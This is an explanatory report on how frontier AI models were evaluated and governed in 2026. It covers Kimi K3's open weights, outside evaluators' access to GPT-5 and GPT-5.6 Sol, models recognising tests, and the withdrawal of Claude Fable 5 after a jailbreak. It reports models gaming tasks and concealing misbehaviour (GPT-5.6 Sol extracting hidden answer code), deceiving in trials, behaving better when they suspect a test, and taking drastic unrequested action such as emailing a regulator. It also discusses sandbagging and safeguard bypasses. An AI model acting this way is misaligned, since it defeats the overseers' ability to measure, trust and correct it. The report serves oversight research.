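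American export controls can't restrict K3 itself, because they govern what leaves the United States and K3 came from China. They also generally exclude published software. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting model weights exempted open ones, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Controls on chips could still affect K3's successors. Amodei argues that China cannot build models more powerful than America's without American chips, so restricting them would limit what Chinese developers can later publish. That limit is loose, since K3 came within months of the frontier while such controls were in force.

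A US law against sharing K3's weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that this protection covers computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Courts have not settled whether it also covers weights, which are long lists of numbers that nobody can read as text. A safety rule for companies that sell access to a model would probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing weights.

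### Testing without permission

Open weights make outside testing much easier. An evaluator who wants to fine-tune a closed model, examine its internals or switch off its filters needs the developer's help. Anyone with enough chips can do this to K3 and publish the results without Moonshot's approval. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval for its public account of the gpt-oss review.

The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and published the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Of the open-weight models Irregular had tested, K3 was the first to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models had begun to solve these challenges only months earlier, in early 2026. K3 solved none of the challenges in a harder set that requires finding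 flaws in real software. Irregular concluded that the best closed models were still clearly better at turning partial progress into a finished attack.

Outsiders have also tested K3's usefulness for biological weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by another developer, describes a trial in which 20 novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. Ten used K3 and ten used an early version of Beam. The K3 group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, but one K3 user scored 56 and the other nine averaged about 1.1. The trial therefore shows that one person got much further with K3, but it can't show how often that would happen.

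Beam's developer ran this trial to judge the marginal risk of releasing Beam, and treated the result as slight evidence that Beam was safer than K3. K3's release thus lowered Beam's marginal risk, as earlier open models had lowered that of gpt-oss.

A bad finding after release can still do some good, although it can't take K3 away from anyone who has already downloaded it. It can lead software makers to fix the kinds of flaws that the model exploits well, and persuade hosts to add filters or stop offering the model. Governments can use it to decide which models their own staff and critical industries may use. Moonshot could also consider it before publishing K3's successor.

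The best chance to act on a bad finding came in the 11 days when K3 was available only through Moonshot's servers. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on the seventh day, so Moonshot could have delayed releasing the weights if the results had been alarming, but nothing obliged it to. A longer interval would help, and customers abroad could test the model during that time without needing a law that applies in Beijing. But they could not test it as thoroughly as they could with the weights. K3's hosting arrangements limited the two institutes to a selection of their hacking tests, and outsiders cannot run a worst-case fine-tuning test until the developer shares the weights.

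## GPT-5 to GPT-5.6: what outside evaluators are allowed to see

Outsiders can test Kimi K3 as they like, but with a closed model the developer decides which versions they can test, for how long, and what else they learn about it. The developer may also have a say in what outsiders publish. METR, one of the outside reviewers of the gpt-oss tests, evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and described its access both times.

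### Three weeks with GPT-5

METR assessed whether GPT-5 could cause severe harm by acting on its own. It received a first version of the model on July 10 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1, six days before the release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI's system card, the company's public report on GPT-5's safety, says the work took three weeks.

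METR's main measure is the "time horizon". METR times how long skilled people take to complete a range of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had a time horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes.

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. To help METR tell the difference, OpenAI let it read the reasoning GPT-5 wrote before answering in some tests. METR had another AI model check 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. The automated review also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

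OpenAI also answered questions that METR could not settle by testing. The company said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained GPT-5 to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR said this information made it much more confident than in its earlier pre-release evaluations. But these were OpenAI's assertions about its own model, so some of METR's confidence depended on the company being candid and well informed.

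METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to copy itself and survive outside OpenAI's control. METR thought these conclusions would also hold for a somewhat better model. That margin was useful in November 2025, when METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, to be a low-risk incremental improvement. An evaluation with a stated margin can therefore still apply to versions released after the one tested, which partly answers the objection that models change after an audit.

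Even with the margin, an evaluation just before release can come too late. METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because even before release a dangerous model can do harm inside the company and thieves can steal its weights. It recommended assessing such risks before or during training.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR (2026) published its findings on June 26 but did not say how many days it had for the evaluation. On the same day, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners. The US government had requested this limited release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

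METR tried to measure the time horizon again, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
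| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a regulator had barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's usual scoring rule and failed under either of the others. Anyone basing a release decision on such a test has to settle the scoring rules in advance, including how to score conduct the test's designers did not expect.

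METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach "Critical", the top level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its main conclusion relied more on OpenAI's evidence than on its own experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, went further and placed the model below even the lower "High" level for self-improvement. OpenAI did treat the model as High in hacking and in biology and chemistry, which METR's evaluation did not focus on.

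METR also did not certify that the model was well behaved. It had mainly tested the model's abilities, and both its own observations and incidents disclosed by OpenAI showed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found the disclosures somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably notice worse ones. It said it might worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

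This reasoning is sensible, but it would be a poor standard for passing an audit, because both frequent misbehaviour and its absence could be bad signs. METR said evaluators could not resolve the question in a traditional pre-release evaluation because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. One way to provide that access is embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company.

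### The right to publish

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's accounts of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6. METR understood informally that they would check for confidential material and leave its conclusions alone. It says the review of the GPT-5.6 account did not change its conclusions or tone. Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions to the GPT-5 account covered details of OpenAI's answers, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report, and did not affect the conclusions.

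METR warned that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability", because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes a contract clause that makes the outputs of an unreleased model confidential and requires testers to get written approval before they publish work based on them. The restriction therefore applies when a warning would be most useful, while the company can still change its release plans.

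OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it free access to models. Taking no payment removes one conflict of interest, but a company can still decline to invite an evaluator back, and an evaluator that specialises in unreleased models has little work without invitations.

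### Testing time at other companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight developers' outside testing. Much of the information comes from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access to the model | Publication | Finished before broad internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Version trained without refusals, filters off | Company reviews pre-release results | No |
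| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Early version through an API | Company reviews | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Filters off | Company staff write the reports | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Over 5 weeks | Version trained without refusals, filters off | Company reviews | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Version trained without refusals, filters off | Free after release | Yes |
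| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No outside testing mentioned | | | |

xAI seems to do best on time, but it did not name its evaluators, so nobody else can judge whether they were independent or competent. Google did not name its evaluators either. They sent their data to the company, whose own experts rated how severe the problems were and wrote the reports. Z.ai's outside tester was an academy under a Chinese government ministry. Llama 4 and R1 have public weights, so the developers with the least ability to correct a mistake after release were among those with no outside testing to report.

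More recent evaluators have often had less time than METR had with GPT-5. miclchen lists eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. The list is incomplete because many companies don't publish these figures, and miclchen relied on an AI model's research with spot checks. Still, all three periods are far shorter than the 20 business days the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most such evaluations.

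Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that went wrong. Longer testing may delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer describe the released version.

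### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out what testers can learn from different kinds of access. With black-box access, they can only send requests to the model and read its outputs. They can prove that a model is capable of something dangerous by getting it to do it, but they can't prove that it is incapable, because nobody can try every possible request. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

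Black-box testers learn much more if the developer gives them several versions of a model. In SecureBio's longer biology tests, the protected version of GPT-5 refused every prompt. A version trained to answer everything scored 0.825 on a virology design test, close to the 0.830 of the equivalent version of o3, according to OpenAI's system card. With only the protected version, testers would have learned only that the safeguards worked on those prompts.

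White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Testers can use it to build stronger attacks, fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, and look for evidence that it lacks certain abilities or biases. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but might miss the cases where it panders. If a white-box tester finds that nothing in the model's activations distinguishes the two groups, that is stronger evidence that it doesn't adapt its answers to their politics. Grey-box access gives a partial view, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word.

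Outside-the-box access is access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model, including training data, code and internal test results. It lets an auditor trace a problem to its cause and judge whether the developer acted responsibly. Access to the weights cannot show whether the developer skipped a test it had promised to run.

In these terms, METR had black-box access to both OpenAI models and some outside-the-box information from the company's answers and incident reports. Each kind of access can reveal things the others can't. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for someone who has seen all the training data.

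Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, has the strongest practical case for deeper access. It ran GPT-5 through more than 4,600 trials designed to tempt it into deceiving people. GPT-5 did so in about 4% of them, half of o3's rate. Apollo could also read some of the model's reasoning, in which GPT-5 regularly considered what a test was for and what the "grader" wanted. Apollo therefore found it hard to say how much of the improvement was honesty and how much was good behaviour during a test. From the outputs alone, the improvement would have looked clear.

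Three Apollo researchers co-wrote the 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, which argued that white-box methods can find problems that are hard to provoke by prompting. Evaluators have an interest in calling for more access, but Apollo has also been willing to withhold a verdict. In early 2026, it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. This is a useful precedent because an evaluator that always reports something, however little time it had, can make a weak test look like a clean result.

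### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels so that companies and evaluators can say precisely what access a test involved. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Black-box access to several versions, including one without refusals; reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Full view of the internals; custom methods of fine-tuning |
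| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, safeguards, summary of internal findings | Details of how the company ran its tests; settings and tools | Full internal test reports and transcripts; breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor update or low-risk model | Significant jump in abilities | Very large jump, where release depends on the result |

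METR evaluated GPT-5 for three weeks, or about 15 business days. This was one of the longest evaluations on record, but it was still too short to meet Level 1's time requirement. Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 is clearly feasible for the leading companies, because it is unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

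Developers of open-weight models have particularly good reason to offer Level 2 before release. Users will be able to fine-tune the model and read its word probabilities from the first day, so evaluators need to do the same. The company also discloses little extra, since it is about to publish the model.

### How far data can replace access

More access is not always the best way to improve an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors in three kinds of audit. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how much data it had, and how large the auditor was.

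In a test using 1,650 small, purpose-built models, an auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the auditor was reasonably large. Seeing more of the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Unfair treatment shows up in a model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs has most of the information needed to measure it.

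Another auditor had to detect a developer who secretly swapped a model's real response for its response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored this by how often the auditor rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With access only to the model's final predictions, the auditor scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the internals added about 0.19 on average. This matters for evaluators who test through an API, because they have to trust that the answers come from the model the company intends to release.

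The last experiment was about lies told by four open-weight language models, and it was scored in the same way. With 3,000 example conversations and no access to the internals, the auditor scored 0.90. With only 100 examples and access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with that layer and 3,000 examples it scored 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing for most of the models. An auditor could therefore get most of the benefit of internal access from one layer, which reveals much less than the full weights.

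These auditors were poor at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. Training on more examples often made this worse, perhaps because the auditors became too specialised. The models in the training examples had been instructed to lie. Such examples are convenient to produce, but they may have little in common with cases where a model deceives without being told to.

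The exact figures would not carry over to a test for dangerous knowledge of biology, and the two experiments on fairness and manipulation used models far simpler than GPT-5. But the results suggest that rules about access should depend on what the auditor is trying to find out. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internals might reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but an auditor looking for manipulation should not accept that trade.

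### Trade secrets and security

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have worked out details of a closed model's design from the word probabilities it returned. A dishonest evaluator could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Even an honest evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes up skilled staff's time.

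Some companies have even questioned whether deep access is useful. In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for audits like the fairness experiment, but not for audits where the system's outputs reveal little.

Most of the security problems have workable solutions. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tests through a special API, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room at the company. They compare this with nuclear safeguards, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors to visit sites. They also argue that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because competitors regularly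 try to hire them.

A more systematic answer comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, which consulted 39 experts from companies, government and civil society. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with it
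- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the test ends

They rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, from sending queries to seeing the training data or the computing infrastructure. They then match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible. For example, an evaluator might get only the access a test requires, for a fixed period. They also want the field to agree on common terms and levels of access, adopt shared standards for secure testing, and revise both as threats change.

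Google supported the project, which covers only closed models. Its approach is still useful to both sides, because a company that refuses access on security grounds would have to name the risk and explain why the matching control is not enough. The proposals do not oblige any company to grant access. They also do not justify a veto over an evaluator's conclusions, since a company can protect its secrets by removing technical details without changing those conclusions.

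### Models that recognise a test

Even an auditor with unlimited access has to worry that a model behaves differently when tested. METR saw GPT-5 reason that it was being evaluated and adapt its approach to the kind of evaluation it thought it was in. In one case it identified the exact test, but in others it guessed wrong. Apollo found that GPT-5 voiced such suspicions less often in trials where it acted deceptively, which is some evidence that it behaved better when it thought it was being checked.

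*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attempt to make tests harder for models to recognise. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one AI model creates a scenario, simulates the people and software in it, and observes how the tested model behaves. In earlier research with similar audits, some models had said they suspected a test in 17% to 21% of cases.

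Their main technique uses more computing power on each step of the scenario. The auditing model drafts several versions of its next move, a copy of the model under test criticises them for seeming artificial, and the most realistic version goes into the test. In one set of experiments, a judging model scored how much suspicion the tested models voiced. The average score fell from 24% to 2% of the maximum for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 13% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 19% to under 1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

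A model may be able to tell a test from a real conversation without saying so. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also showed each model a test transcript and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the test transcript were a perfect imitation, the model would choose it about half the time.

| Model | Ordinary test judged more realistic | Improved test judged more realistic |
|---|---|---|
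| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 very rarely mentioned that it might be in a test, but when asked to pick out the real conversation, it was correct 99% of the time in the ordinary tests. This does not prove that it recognized the tests while taking them. Even so, auditors should not assume that a model mistook a test for real use just because it did not mention the test.

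Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing power to run much longer tests that explored several versions of a scenario. The worst behaviour from each of these tests was more concerning than what the realistic tests found, but the scenarios were far less lifelike. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, most of the longer tests' advantage disappeared once they excluded scenarios that had strayed from the purpose of the test. The realistic tests strayed too, especially with GPT-5.5.

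Realism also changed which problems appeared. Concerning behaviour became more common in both Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less common in GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's worst behaviour had been drastic, unrequested action, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic scenarios rarely included the extreme situations that provoked it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. Auditors need a wide search to find out how bad a model's behaviour can get and realistic tests to learn how it usually behaves, and they may not have the budget for both.

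Anthropic provided most of the computing power for this study and employs one of its senior authors. The results are not favourable to Anthropic's models, though, and the two Claude models in the table still recognised most of the improved tests.

Deeper access may help somewhat. Auditors who can read a model's reasoning can see the suspicions it puts into words, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that activations could help reveal sandbagging. But the lie detectors did poorly on unfamiliar lies, which is a reason not to rely on activations yet. Until such methods improve, auditors can report how a model behaved under certain conditions, but can't guarantee that it will behave the same way in use.

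### When access can replace an audit

Evaluator access can be a good alternative to a formal audit when the aim is to explore risks that have no agreed pass mark, as long as the developer is willing to act on what the evaluators find. For example, GPT-5.6's cheating spoiled the planned measurement but was itself an important finding.

Access alone is not enough when other people have to rely on the result. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release, or a hospital choosing a model, needs to know what standard the evaluator applied and that the company could not have suppressed a bad verdict. METR acknowledged that its evaluations of OpenAI's models did not provide the second assurance. For these purposes, the auditor also needs published criteria, enough time and the right to publish its conclusions.

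The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. To check that a product refuses certain requests, an auditor needs only to send them. To check that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the auditor needs versions without refusals and, if outsiders will be able to modify the model, permission to fine-tune it. To check that a company followed its own safety rules, as the yearly audit in Illinois does, the auditor needs records and interviews more than the model's weights.

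Outsiders can examine a model's weights once the developer publishes them, but by then it is too late to stop the release. They still cannot see the company's training records or internal test results. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore first give evaluators the model, those records and several weeks to work.

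## Claude Fable 5: a model released, withdrawn and released again

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a closed model, on June 9, 2026, after testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign user, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. It returned on July 1 with an extra safeguard. No federal law set a test that Fable 5 had to pass before release, so officials used export controls to stop it. Much of the dispute that followed was about which standard the model had failed to meet.

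### Testing before the launch

Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, uses the same model, so the safety of its release depended mainly on its safeguards.

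The most important of these were classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block any that look dangerous. When they blocked a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a "safety margin" meant to ensure that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model*, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

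The US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff tried to defeat the safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) points out that the company never promised perfect safeguards. At launch, Anthropic had warned that every safeguard in the industry could be beaten in narrow ways, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The tests therefore measured how hard the safeguards were to beat, and Anthropic expected a narrow failure after release.

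### From release to shutdown

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary testing framework |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11 | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have found a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls; Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
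| June 26 | The department lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies contacted officials about the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

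The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Another source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

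They also disagree about whether the government had cleared the release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says it had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, while officials complain that it failed to "honor" the new executive order. That complaint is hard to assess because there was not yet a procedure to follow when Anthropic released the model on June 9. The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the testing framework.

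The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

### A narrow flaw or a security threat

Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the marginal risk was therefore close to zero, and the technique had reached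 only into the safety margin.

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response went far beyond what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

The government gave several reasons for acting. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that officials rejected Anthropic's comparison with other models and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Sacks argued that anything that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. These reasons are connected, because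 a foreign agency that could defeat Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5.

The White House also said it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier because Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company revoked the access without any such threat. A company spokesperson said officials did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the Fable 5 weakness.

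In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

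Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence. It named other models that could do the same things, while the government released no evidence that Fable 5 had done anything more dangerous. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and showing that other models could match the results in Amazon's report does not prove that the same technique would never have produced more dangerous results from Fable 5. Officials who heard about the weakness on a Thursday night could reasonably have wanted a pause of a few days to investigate, but a shutdown of almost three weeks needed stronger evidence than they offered.

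### Why withdrawal was possible

Amazon warned of the weakness two days after the release, although testers had spent weeks examining the model and had either missed it or not considered it important. The number of users makes this less surprising. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million people had access and one in 10,000 spent an hour trying to get round the safeguards, they would spend 20,000 hours in total, probably several times as many as the testers did. Longer testing before release would narrow that gap but not close it.

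As a fix, Anthropic later trained a new classifier, in consultation with the government, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Because Fable 5 is a closed model, Anthropic could install the classifier for every user at once, just as it could switch the model off within hours of receiving the letter.

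If the model had been open-weight, neither step would have affected existing copies. Amazon's discovery would hardly have mattered either, because users could have left out the classifiers. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 largely in safeguards that exist only while the developer controls the servers.

*Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had made much the same argument for itself in June as the open-weights letter made in July. Both objected to restrictions imposed ahead of evidence of harm. But if officials restrict a closed model too early, they can restore access, and if they act too late, they can still end it. With an open-weights model, they can lift a restriction imposed too early, but they cannot end access once the weights are public.

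### What the shutdown cost

Customers who had built Fable 5 into their work lost it overnight, as did security teams. The order was meant to keep hacking tools from hostile users, but it also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to find and fix flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Some approved US organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, but the foreign partners waited longer.

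Anthropic says the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If the company is right that the weakness was trivial, the fix made the model less useful and only slightly safer.

Anthropic could have responded in a more limited way, by training the new classifier while the model stayed online or by temporarily blocking all security-related requests, but the form of the order ruled this out. Export controls regulate who may receive something, so the government banned foreign users, although the problem was what the model would do for any user.

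### No published standard

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence. The department has often used these letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never to bar every foreign national from a product. Export lawyers also questioned whether the power applied, because the rules do not control remote access and people use Fable 5 remotely without receiving a copy.

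The letter did not state which test Fable 5 had failed or what would count as a fix. An official told Axios that other models did not surpass the level set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Developers could not look up what that level was. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

A rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop almost every release, as Anthropic pointed out, because every current model has such weaknesses. It could also discourage companies from inviting outsiders to look for them. A usable standard has to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the current version scores a jailbreak on four points:

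- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the June weakness would score very low on the first point and fairly low on the second. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic told officials the technique was relatively simple. The draft doesn't yet specify how to combine the scores or what total would justify taking a model offline. Because companies that sell these models are writing the draft, a government would need to set its own threshold.

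The controls ended through negotiation. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's final letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" implies a licensing power that no law had given the department.

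### Federal testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

The government already had a way to test models before release. CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration, MeriTalk reports. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI can test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. By May 5, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased.

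These agreements give government testers better access than most private evaluators get, but they do not give CAISI a veto. The public also learns little about the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

Executive Order 14409 added a second system, which covers only hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) describes three steps. First, agencies develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects government networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Finally, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up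 to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners.

Thirty days is about 20 working days, the minimum Charnock and colleagues recommend for any outside evaluation. But the thirty days are a maximum, so an evaluation can be much shorter. Because only hacking counts under the order, a model could be very useful for making a biological weapon and still not become a covered model.

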